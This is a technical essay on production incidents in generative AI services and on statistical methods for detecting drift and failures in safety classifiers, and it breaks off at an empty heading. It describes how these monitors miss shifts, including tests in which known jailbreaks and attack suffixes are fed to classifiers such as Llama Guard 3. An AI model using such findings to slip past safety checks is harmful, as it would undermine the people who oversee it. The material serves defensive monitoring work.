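*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services with incidents in the company's other cloud services.

| | Generative AI | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
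| False alarms among incidents found by monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents found by people | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors found | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate (company's own units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The monitors for generative AI thus missed more and raised more false alarms. One reason is that these services were young. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Such tools can count failed calls, but they count a call that returns a bad answer as successful, so users were often the ones who reported bad answers.

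To study symptoms and causes, the researchers read a smaller set of severe incidents with detailed explanations. Of these, 49.8% involved slow or failing services and 35.7% involved failed deployments. The remaining 14.5% involved invalid outputs, either poor answers (10.7%) or malfunctioning content filters (3.8%). The filter malfunctions were failures of safety checks in the strict sense, because the filters either let harmful content through or blocked valid requests.

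Infrastructure caused 27.2% of the severe incidents, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, incorrect use by customers 14.1%, and operators' mistakes 12.7%. Bugs in content filters alone caused 2.2%. Data shift is not a category, and the fixes give no sign that it was a hidden cause. Engineers improvised a remedy in 22.4% of cases, and 19.7% of incidents cleared up on their own. Rolling back a change fixed 15.2% and new code only 7.6%. Retraining, the standard remedy for data shift, is not among the listed fixes.

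A later study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), classified all 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs finished models. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model, mostly because requests timed out or the engine ran out of resources. Another 20% came from infrastructure, 16% from model configuration and 4% from operations. Automatic systems detected 74% of the incidents. In nearly half, engineers only watched until the problem passed, and 28% needed an urgent fix to code or configuration.

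This kind of evidence is narrow because each of the 156 incidents in the error table has an HTTP error code, the number a server returns when a request fails. A fraud classifier that approves a stolen card returns the code for success, so the table would not include its mistake.

Changes in use can still cause some of these failures. Ranganathan and colleagues describe one case in which a burst of traffic with unusual settings overwhelmed several models. For a safety check, an overload like this can be as dangerous as a loss of accuracy. Suppose the marketplace lets a message through whenever its classifier does not return a score in time, and a tenth of requests time out on the sale day. Of the 9,500 harmful messages that the classifier would have caught, 950 reach users unchecked. The number missed rises from 500 to 1,450, even though the classifier's accuracy on the messages it scores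 has not changed.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The company eventually found three unrelated faults, summarised in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*.

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident log, the fault affected a small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August and grew worse from 29 August until the fix on 4 September. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it hit 16% of them.
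- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of three models, starting on 25 August. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* mentions odd characters and broken code in the answers.
- A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, affected how Claude Haiku 3.5 selected its next words for almost two weeks.

From the outside, these faults looked a lot like a data shift. The model names stayed the same, most answers were fine, and the complaints had no obvious pattern because each fault affected different models on different dates.

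Anthropic's evaluations mostly missed the problems users were reporting. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. In its incident log, Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping it isolate the bugs.

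Dilution may have been another reason. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of test questions correctly, but only 80% on faulty servers that receive 16% of requests. Its overall accuracy drops by 1.6 points, to 88.4%. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone can move the score by about 2.6 points in either direction, so the drop would be easy to miss. If the team sent all 500 questions to the faulty servers, the score would fall by about 10 points.

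### Telling a fault from a shift

| Check | Software fault | Change in traffic | Change in rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send saved inputs through the live system again | Outputs change | Outputs stay the same | Outputs stay the same |
| Compare servers that get similar traffic | Some do worse | All do about equally badly | All do about equally badly |
| Look at what happened just before | A release or a new setting | A sale or news event | A new policy |
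| Return to the previous software version | Errors go away | Errors continue | Errors continue |

Replaying saved inputs is the most direct of these checks, since the traffic and the labels cannot have changed. It works only if the inputs take the same route as customers' requests, through every type of server. For models whose answers vary, the team has to run each input repeatedly and compare error rates, because two different answers may both be normal.

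Comparing servers would have helped identify the cause at Anthropic. A discussion of the company's postmortem, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), quotes the company as saying that less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI platform were misrouted. That figure covers almost three weeks and the 16% figure covers a single hour, but the gap is so large that a general change in what people asked is a poor explanation. The timing also fits a fault, because the routing error grew on the day the company made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers.

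When a company releases new software for a sale, the timing of errors can mislead the team about their cause. The team could replay an ordinary week's messages through the new version and the sale day's messages through the old one. If the new version makes more errors on the ordinary messages than the old one did, the software is at fault. If the old version also makes more errors than usual on the sale messages, the traffic has changed, which can be true even when the software is also at fault.

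A team that mistakes a fault for a data shift may retrain its classifier on corrupted inputs, and the new model will be wrong once someone repairs the fault. Hex, a data-analysis company, relays a warning from the engineer Chip Huyen that internal errors cause much of what looks like drift on dashboards. Checking recent releases first is sensible for this reason and because a rollback is usually faster than collecting labels.

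Anthropic had similar trouble again in 2026, from deliberate changes to Claude Code, its programming tool. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, then introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for more than an hour. In April, it instructed the model to keep its answers short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced it at first.

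The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, which evidently did not cover resumed sessions well enough. The instruction to be brief had also passed weeks of testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test only after they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of evaluations. A safety check that relies on a language model has the same weakness, since editing its prompt to improve speed or reduce cost can change its verdicts.

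Some investigations never find a single cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a team investigating complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, found no large fault. The team blamed a mixture of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time, some of which new features had encouraged. In January 2026, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, reported another software problem that had been in released versions since 1 October, a month before the team published its findings. Failing to find a software fault is therefore weak evidence that the data shifted.

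### What the reports leave out

Incident databases contain failures that someone noticed, and crashes are easier to notice than wrong decisions. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) ran seven focus groups with practitioners and describe machine-learning systems as failing silently, by making wrong decisions. Underwood (2021) writes in *ML Outage Fable* that many incidents are first discovered in public because model quality is hard to monitor.

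This can distort the apparent causes a great deal. Let D be the number of failures from data shifts and S the number from software faults, and let r_D and r_S be the shares of each that enter the records. The recorded share of data shifts is

D r_D / (D r_D + S r_S).

If software faults and shifts are equally common, but teams record 80% of the faults and 10% of the shifts, then shifts will make up only about 11% of the records. None of these studies measures r_D, the share of shifts that teams record, so they cannot show how common shifts are.

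The selection of incidents adds to the problem. Both Microsoft studies analyse causes only in severe incidents. Chen and colleagues also required a detailed explanation, which a puzzling fall in accuracy may never get, and assigned each incident to one main category. Ranganathan and colleagues chose three months partly to avoid seasonal effects, which is reasonable for their purpose but excludes the Christmas sales.

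Companies also decide what outsiders learn. Chen and colleagues could publish percentages but not the number of incidents, and Anthropic said it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. OpenAI reported on its status page that its abuse and fraud prevention systems had wrongly limited some Codex accounts. These were false positives from a safety check, but OpenAI did not explain in the notice what caused them.

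A survey of 91 practitioners gives a different picture. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports that poor model performance was the most common kind of problem, at 38%, ahead of slow responses (25%) and infrastructure (14%). This is the best support here for the claim that data cause these problems, but it is weak because the 38% combines data shifts with badly formatted data and rare cases the model had never seen, and it relies on what people remember.

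### How many teams monitor their models

The survey figure Murphy and Underwood cite, that half of practitioners did not monitor performance, is towards the middle of a wide range. Naveed and colleagues found that 23% of their respondents did not monitor their systems. They also cite a survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, in which most models in production had no monitoring. In DataTalks.Club's *Machine Learning & MLOps*, a community survey for 2024–2025, 58% did not monitor models, compared with 30% in the next edition.

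That fall may overstate progress, because 38% of the earlier group deployed no models and so had nothing to monitor, compared with 17% of the later group. The surveys also used different questions. A team that tracks only response times may count as monitoring, even though response times would not reveal a missed scam.

Monitoring was the most common challenge in both the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's *The State of Production ML in 2024* (2024), where 45% chose it, and its *The State of Production ML in 2025* (2025), where 42% did. Only 16% of the practitioners in Naveed and colleagues' survey said they usually find and fix a problem in less than a day. For the rest, a one-day sale could end before they fixed a problem it caused.

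### Incidents that name an event

Neither the Google review nor the Microsoft studies report promotions, policy changes or news events as a category of cause. One of Naveed and colleagues' respondents did mention Black Friday sales crashing recommendation engines, but those engines failed because they couldn't handle the load, and a crash is easy to notice.

The clearest case of an event upsetting a safety check is still the sepsis alert that a Michigan hospital switched off during the first months of COVID-19. That case became known through medical research, and the detailed account of Taobao's sales comes from a paper that describes an old method's failures to justify a new one. Companies could document more such cases with little effort by adding a field to their incident records for any sale, rule change or major news story in progress when the errors began. To find out whether errors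 are more common during events, they would also need to measure errors on comparable days without an event.

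## Detecting change when correct labels arrive

Once a team has correct labels for recent items, it can track the safety check's errors directly, recording 1 for each labelled item the check got wrong and 0 for each it got right. The detectors described here monitor this sequence and raise an alarm when errors become too frequent. They measure what the team cares about, but they depend on labels, which can arrive late and rarely cover the harm that the check missed.

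### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method that the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Let xₙ be 1 or 0 for the nth labelled item and p₀ the normal error rate. The team chooses an allowance k and an alarm level h. Starting from S₀ = 0, it calculates

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − p₀ − k)

and raises an alarm when Sₙ reaches h.

Suppose the normal error rate is 5%, the allowance is 0.05 and the alarm level is 2. Each error adds 0.9 to the sum, and each correct verdict subtracts 0.1. At the normal error rate, the sum falls by an average of 0.05 per item, so it stays near zero. If the error rate rises to 15%, the sum grows by an average of 0.05 per item and takes about 2 / 0.05 = 40 labelled items to reach the alarm level.

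Dividing the alarm level by the average step is an approximation that *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) derives for high alarm levels. At a level as low as 2, the floor at zero helps the sum recover from runs of correct verdicts, and an exact calculation gives an average of 29 items.

The allowance determines which shifts CUSUM can detect reliably. If errors rose from 5% to only 8%, the sum would still tend to fall, and any alarm would be mostly due to chance.

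*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general version. Each observation changes the running total by the logarithm of how many times likelier that observation is after the shift than before. If the error rate rises from 5% to 15%, an error adds 1.10 and a correct verdict subtracts 0.11, nearly the same ratio as in the simple version. When false alarms are rare, this version has close to the shortest possible worst-case delay, provided that the items are independent and the team knows both error rates. Neither condition is likely to hold in a sale, because a scammer who sends one script to 500 buyers causes 500 related errors, and nobody knows the new error rate beforehand.

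Page-Hinkley is a variant that replaces the fixed normal rate with x̄ᵢ, the average of all the items up to item i:

mₙ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ).

It raises an alarm when mₙ exceeds its lowest value so far by more than λ. The team doesn't need to know the normal error rate but does need a stable period to start from, and a slow rise in errors can raise the average too. Common software defaults are δ = 0.005 and λ = 50. With these, detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 15% would take more than 500 labelled items.

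### DDM and ADWIN

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate pₙ since its last reset and the standard error sₙ = √(pₙ(1 − pₙ)/n). It stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when pₙ + sₙ was lowest. It gives a warning when

pₙ + sₙ ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

and an alarm when the 2 becomes a 3. These multiples are its main settings. As *Learning under Concept Drift* explains, DDM starts training a new model at the warning and switches to it at the alarm. A fraud team could use the warning to call in extra reviewers.

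DDM assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate does not rise unless something has changed. It also takes longer to detect a change after a long stable period, because pₙ averages over all items since the reset. If errors arrive at exactly the expected rates, a rise from 5% to 15% triggers the alarm after about 160 items if it follows 1,000 normal items, and after about 450 if it follows 10,000.

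ADWIN ("adaptive windowing") keeps a window of recent items and compares the error rates in an older and a newer part of it, trying many places to make the cut. If the parts contain n₀ and n₁ items, n in total, it raises an alarm when their error rates differ by more than

ε = √[½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)].

It then discards the older part. The main setting, δ, is often 0.002 and limits the chance of a false alarm at each check. The chance of at least one false alarm over thousands of checks can be much higher, and some newer tests limit that overall chance instead.

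ADWIN assumes that items are independent, but it doesn't require a preset normal error rate or a fixed window length. After 10,000 items at a 5% error rate, its basic formula needs about 920 items at 15% to raise an alarm. Software usually uses a tighter formula that accounts for the variance of the errors and needs fewer items.

### When labels come late

If labels take three days and the sale lasts two, the first label from the sale arrives a day after it ends, so no detector that relies on labels can catch the change during the sale, whatever its settings. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured the effect of late labels in a simulation where a detector normally found a concept shift after 1,300 items. Delaying the labels by 1,000 items moved detection to 2,300, and delaying them by 2,000 moved it to 3,300.

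A late alarm is still useful for the next sale, but to protect buyers during this one, the team needs faster labels. Moderators can label a random sample of messages the same day. At 20 labels an hour, the CUSUM in the example would take about an hour and a half to detect the rise to 15%. Fast labeling is harder for card fraud, because a reviewer often can't tell that a card is stolen until its owner complains.

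### Why missed harm is costly to measure

On the marketplace's sale day, the classifier leaves about 4.9 million messages unflagged, and 500 of them, or one in about 9,800, are harmful. If the review team used its whole daily capacity to check a random sample of 30,000 unflagged messages, it would expect to find three harmful ones.

The overall error rate barely reflects these misses because nearly all the errors are false positives. If the number of missed harmful messages on the sale day tripled to 1,500, the overall rate would rise only from 2.01% to 2.03%. The team therefore needs separate detectors for the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

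The rise from 5% to 15% in the CUSUM example could be this tripling of the marketplace's false negative rate. In that case, every item in the stream must be a harmful message. Only one message in 500 is harmful on the sale day, so finding 29 of them by random sampling means reading about 14,500 messages.

A fall in the share of harmful items caught is harder to detect when few harmful items follow it. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) simulates a fall of 20 percentage points. Its detector found the fall in 19% of runs when about 25 harmful items followed the change, and in 85% when about 250 did.

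### Sampling by score

Reviewers can find more missed harm by reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 100,000 unflagged messages fall in that band and contain 400 of the 500 misses. If the team reads 10,000 of them and 20,000 of the remaining 4.8 million, it would expect to find about 40 misses, compared with three in a random sample of 30,000 unflagged messages.

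To estimate the total number of misses, the team weights each sampled miss by one divided by its chance of being in the sample. A miss from the upper band counts as 10, and one from the rest counts as about 240. The 40 misses near the threshold therefore represent 400. The estimate for the rest is poor because the sample will usually contain no misses from it, and a single one would raise the estimate by about 240. The team still has to keep sampling the rest, because a new scam script that the classifier scores as harmless would be there.

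Prati and de Faria tested this kind of weighting in a simulated credit system. The system learned the outcome for every approved applicant, but for only a tenth of those it flagged as risky. Estimates based only on the known outcomes put the share of bad risks caught 43 percentage points too low. Weighting reduced the average error to 3 points, but single runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

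They also tried filling in each missing label with a calibrated probability from the model. These estimates were off by only about 1 point on average and varied much less. But on real card payments with simulated delays, this method underestimated the share of fraud caught by 14 points, while weighting stayed within half a point. Using probabilities is especially risky when counting missed scams, because a scam with a new script that the model scores at 1% would count as only a hundredth of a miss.

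### Planted test items

A team can also send known harmful messages through the live system between test accounts, where no customer sees them, and count how many the classifier misses. The team knows the correct labels in advance, so it doesn't have to wait for them. With 100 of these messages a day, the CUSUM in the example would detect a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 15% in about seven hours.

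Planted messages would quickly reveal a software fault or a badly chosen threshold. But if the team plants last year's scams while real scammers switch to a new script, the measured miss rate will stay at 5% even if the check misses more of the real scams. Staff can write new variants during the sale, though they may not guess the new script. Planted messages also don't measure false positives or how common harm is, so the team still needs to sample real traffic.

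### What the 2026 benchmarks found

Three benchmarks from 2026 compare these detectors, and they disagree about which are best.

Oda used four kinds of stream, with ten streams of each kind and 20,000 items per stream. Two kinds had a concept shift halfway through, one had only a covariate shift at that point, and one had no change. At default settings, DDM raised an alarm on 80% of the streams with no change. To make the comparison fair, Oda then tried to adjust every detector until it raised no false alarms on a separate set of unchanged streams.

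| Detector | Result after adjusting for no false alarms |
|---|---|
| DDM | No setting tried was free of false alarms |
| EDDM, a variant of DDM | No setting tried was free of false alarms |
| Page-Hinkley | Missed every concept shift of one kind |
| ADWIN | Missed 60% of concept shifts of that kind |

The error-based detectors that Oda could adjust in this way still raised alarms on the covariate shift. Oda treats the shift as harmless to the model, since retraining on 2,000 labels raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. The alarms were a poor reason to retrain, but errors may really have increased, and a safety team would want to know that whatever the cause. Oda's own detector made no mistakes in these tests, but it took 500 to 1,650 items to detect a change. With so few runs, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 9%.

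Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. For each dataset, they tuned the detectors on the other six. They shuffled the data to remove existing drift, inserted a change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each type of change. The table gives average ranks for abrupt changes, where 1 is best and 14 is worst. The ranking accounts for both missed changes and false alarms.

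| Detector | Labels of one class change | One class becomes rarer | Some inputs disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 1.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| STEPD | 2.4 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| ADWIN | 7.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| CUSUM | 9.2 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| DDM | 9.9 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Page-Hinkley | 10.1 | 11.6 | 13.1 |

SEED and STEPD both compare recent errors with a longer history. Cerqueira and colleagues recommend them when a team doesn't know what kind of change to expect. They tested the methods with every label arriving immediately, so their results provide little evidence about fraud checks whose labels take days.

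In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran ten detectors at default settings on 16 datasets. ADWIN found the most changes and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM were slower and had few false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with DDM's result in Oda's test.

The model whose errors the detector monitors may be part of the explanation. On one artificial stream, Iovine and colleagues paired DDM with three classifiers. The average gap between false alarms was 238,456 items with one, 23,130 with another and 1,408 with the third. The benchmarks also count false alarms differently. Iovine and colleagues, for instance, do not penalise repeated alarms about the same change.

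Shuffled data may also make detectors look better than they are. Prati and de Faria set their detectors' alarm levels on shuffled electricity and flight data so that only 5% of runs would have a false alarm. On the same data in its original order, alarms occurred in 68% to 99% of runs where the researchers had inserted no change. When they raised the levels enough to stop these alarms, the detectors were almost unable to find the inserted changes. Real traffic has daily and weekly patterns too, so a marketplace should test a detector on its own classifier's past errors, in their original order.

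Even a change in the share of harmful items can set off DDM. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations, the classifier was right on 90% of harmful items and 70% of harmless ones. When only the share of harmful items changed, the chance of a DDM alarm rose by up to 70 percentage points. Detectors that tracked the error rates on harmful and harmless items separately had almost no extra false alarms.

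### Different alarm levels for different days

A lower alarm level gives faster detection and more false alarms. These are exact averages for the CUSUM in the example.

| Alarm level | Labelled items needed to detect a rise to 15% | Labelled items between false alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 300 |
| 3 | 47 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 67 | 5,300 |

Better detectors can't avoid this trade-off entirely. Xie and colleagues give a lower bound on the average delay when false alarms are rare, which is approximately

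ln(A) / D,

where A is the average number of items between false alarms. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the error stream after the shift differs from the one before. For a rise from 5% to 15%, D is 0.070, so making false alarms ten times rarer costs about 33 more labelled items. For a rise from 5% to 7%, D is only 0.0038, and the cost is about 610.

*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no single alarm level is best for every dataset, model and way of adapting. It also proves that the best changing level is at least as good as the best fixed one, which is unsurprising because a changing level can stay constant. The paper's method adjusts the level after each alarm by comparing a model that adapted to the supposed change with one that did not. On flight data, it cut the number of alarms from 36 to 3 and raised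 accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. But it needs labelled data from after the alarm, so it could finish adjusting only after a sale has ended.

When a team knows the date of a likely shift, it can change the alarm level in advance. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a Bayesian form of change detection, which starts from the probability of a shift at each point in time. Suppose the evidence is 50 times as likely if a shift has happened as if it has not. In an ordinary hour, when the prior chance of a shift is one in a thousand, this evidence raises the probability to about 5%. At the start of a sale, when the prior chance is one in two, it raises the probability to about 98%.

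With 100 planted messages a day, the marketplace could use level 4 on ordinary days and have a false alarm about every 53 days. For the two-day sale, it could switch to level 2 and detect a rise to 15% in about seven hours instead of 16. The sale would then have roughly an even chance of a false alarm, which is acceptable if staff are already on duty and the first response is only to read more messages. If the marketplace used level 2 all year, the team would get a false alarm every three days and might start to ignore the alarms.

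The normal error rate in the formula may need to change as well. If past sales raised the false positive rate from 2% to 3% without causing trouble, a detector that still uses 2% may raise alarms about an increase the team expects. The team can use 3% during the sale and go back to 2% afterwards.

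## Detecting change without labels

Labels for messages sent during a sale may arrive after it ends, but the messages and their scores are available immediately. A team can compare these with the reference data and raise an alarm if they differ too much. Some newer methods also estimate how many of the classifier's decisions are wrong. None of these methods can detect a change in the correct labels if nothing else changes.

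### Three measures of difference

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares two sets of numbers, such as a classifier's scores on the reference data and its most recent scores. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores at or below x, and F_now(x) the same share for the recent scores. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = maxₓ |F_now(x) − F_ref(x)|.

Suppose the reference scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.70, and today's are 0.15, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. The gap is widest at 0.30, because four of the five reference scores are at or below it but only one of today's is. So D = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is weak evidence of a change, because two samples of five from the same distribution differ by at least this much 36% of the time.

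The population stability index (PSI) sorts the numbers into groups first. If group j contains a share qⱼ of the reference data and Pⱼ of the current data, then

PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ).

With the same ten scores and three groups (below 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.5, and above 0.5), the reference shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and today's are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The middle group adds nothing and each of the others adds 0.4 × ln 3 = 0.44, for a total of 0.88.

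Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether borrowers still resemble those in the data behind a credit model, because they may have to wait a year to see who defaults. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that financial companies typically treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift. A fixed limit is risky because the size of chance differences depends on the sample size. With ten groups, a large reference set and no real change, the PSI averages about 0.09 for 100 messages but only 0.0009 for 10,000. A team can set a better limit by simulation, drawing many samples from the reference distribution to see how high the PSI gets by chance. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes this method. With very large samples, however, even a trivial change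 will exceed such a limit.

Du Pisanie and colleagues also warn that these measures cannot distinguish a change in customers from a change in how a company measures them. For example, a credit model might treat recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, every customer has one more enquiry and looks riskier, even though their actual risk hasn't changed.

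Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare embeddings, the long lists of numbers with which a model represents each text. It uses a similarity function k, often

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 for very different ones. The setting σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = (average k between different reference items) + (average k between different current items) − 2 × (average k between a reference item and a current item).

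This example calculates MMD² by hand, using single scores instead of embeddings and setting σ to 0.5. The reference scores are 0.1 and 0.2, and the current scores are 0.7 and 0.9. The similarity is 0.98 within the reference pair and 0.92 within the current pair. The four similarities across the pairs are 0.49, 0.28, 0.61 and 0.38, which average 0.44. MMD² is therefore 0.98 + 0.92 − 2 × 0.44, or about 1.03 before rounding the inputs. If both pairs came from the same distribution, the result would be close to zero on average.

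A sale that fills the queue with questions about parcels would change the embeddings even if every question got the same low score as usual. MMD on the embeddings could detect this change, but KS on the scores could not.

### A KS monitor on four safety classifiers

Leong tested KS on four classifiers that score prompts for harm. Two were small models and two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, were large language models. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered sets. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. To set the alarm level, Leong ran 50 streams with no shift, recorded the highest KS value in each, and took the 97th percentile. Leong ran 20 random repetitions of each combination of classifier, shift and window size, for 800 runs in total.

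The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, but Leong counted a detection as valid only if the alarm came after the shift began and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. 694 runs (86.8%) met both conditions. The average delay was about 40 messages with a window of 100 and 46 with a window of 200. The table gives the average delay in messages for each classifier and shift.

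| Classifier | Reworded prompts | Singlish | Long texts | Known jailbreaks | Attack suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

Rewording was much harder to detect through the two large models than through the small ones, so the detection delay measured on one classifier doesn't reliably predict the delay on another.

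The main limit of the experiment is that most of the altered prompts were harmful, while the reference prompts were all harmless. Even a perfect classifier would set off the alarm by giving the harmful prompts high scores. Leong therefore measured how quickly KS detects a change in scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy. With the long texts, for example, Leong's software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only harmless padding in 200 of the 300 examples, but the monitor still raised the alarm.

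The change was also far larger than most real ones, because the altered prompts went from none of the traffic to all of it in one step. In a simulation with smaller shares, KS with a window of 100 detected at least 80% of the shifts only when about 20% of messages were altered. A CUSUM on the scores reached the same detection rate with 4% altered, after about 930 messages. Only 1% of the marketplace's messages are harmful on a normal day, so that share could triple without either method reliably detecting it.

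A larger reference set helps KS detect shifts. In one test, where 30% of the messages eventually came from the altered set, KS detected the shift in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores and in all 10 with 500.

### False alarms on mixed traffic

On the 500-message streams without a shift, false alarm rates ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. A marketplace with a million messages a day processes the equivalent of 2,000 such streams, so even a 2% rate would mean roughly 40 false alarms a day. The marketplace would need a higher alarm threshold or much larger windows to keep staff from ignoring the alarms.

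Real harmless traffic is also more varied than a single test set. Leong combined 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, and scored them with DeBERTa. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong had left out prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, which removed 62% of the creative writing, so the full mixture might have produced even more false alarms. CUSUM gave contradictory results on this traffic, with a false alarm rate that approached 100% in one run and barely changed in another.

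A sale changes the mix of harmless traffic in a similar way, so a marketplace should use messages from an earlier sale to set its alarm level for sale days.

Leong tried MMD on the embeddings in 120 runs, and it detected the shift in all of them as soon as it had a window of 100 shifted messages. The KS windows also included messages from before the shift, so the two delays are not comparable. MMD's false alarm rate was between 0% and 10%, based on only 30 windows per classifier.

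### Estimating errors from confidence

If a well-calibrated classifier gives a message a 90% chance of being harmful and blocks it, that decision has a 10% chance of being wrong. Averaging the chance of error over all messages estimates the classifier's error rate without labels.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a variant called average thresholded confidence (ATC). If a classifier is wrong on 2% of the reference data, ATC finds the confidence level that 2% of the reference verdicts fall below. If 3% of today's verdicts fall below that level, ATC estimates an error rate of 3%. In the paper's tests, mostly on images, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

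Both methods rely on the classifier being less confident when it is wrong, so they will miss a new scam script that the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

### Reading the classifier's internal state

Sandoval and Topcu's method, Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV), uses the classifier's hidden state as well as its score. The hidden state is the list of several thousand numbers from which the classifier computes its verdict. One small model, called a probe, estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is correct, and a second probe does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu trained the probes on examples that GPT-5-Nano labeled according to a written policy. Its labels matched human labels about 92% of the time on one dataset and 93% on the other.

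RCV reverses a verdict when the estimated chance that it is correct falls below 50%. This raised agreement with the policy by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points for all three classifiers on both datasets. It caught 29% to 81% of the harmful items the classifiers had passed. In three of the six classifier-dataset combinations, it also blocked more harmless items than before.

RCV also uses the same estimates for monitoring. It counts the verdicts that the probes rate as doubtful and raises an alarm when a form of CUSUM detects too many. Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training, then added one category at a time to Llama Guard 3's traffic, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They ran each category ten times and compared RCV with KS and ATC.

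| Monitor | Shifts detected | Typical share of added items at the alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCV | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| ATC, adapted to raise alarms | Not reported | Not reported | 90 of 90 |

At the rate the traffic changed, RCV raised its alarm after about 7,300 items and KS after about 8,500, a modest gain given that RCV raises many more false alarms. ATC failed because the share of low-confidence verdicts was 6.1% in the data used to set its alarm level and 7.3% in the test traffic, even though neither contained a shift.

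RCV also missed some shifts. In a further test, Sandoval and Topcu added several categories one after another, updating the reference data to include each new category after a successful repair. Two later categories, fraud and material harm, raised no alarm. By that point, earlier categories made up 54% and 43% of the reference data. Since only an alarm led to new labels, nobody could confirm whether the missed shifts were harmless.

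All of these shifts were simulated and gradual, so the results provide little evidence about sudden changes, such as a sale that starts at midnight. RCV also needs access to the classifier's hidden state, which companies usually lack when they rent the classifier through an online service. Probes that used only the score caught 10 to 48 percentage points less of the missed harm.

### A second opinion from outside

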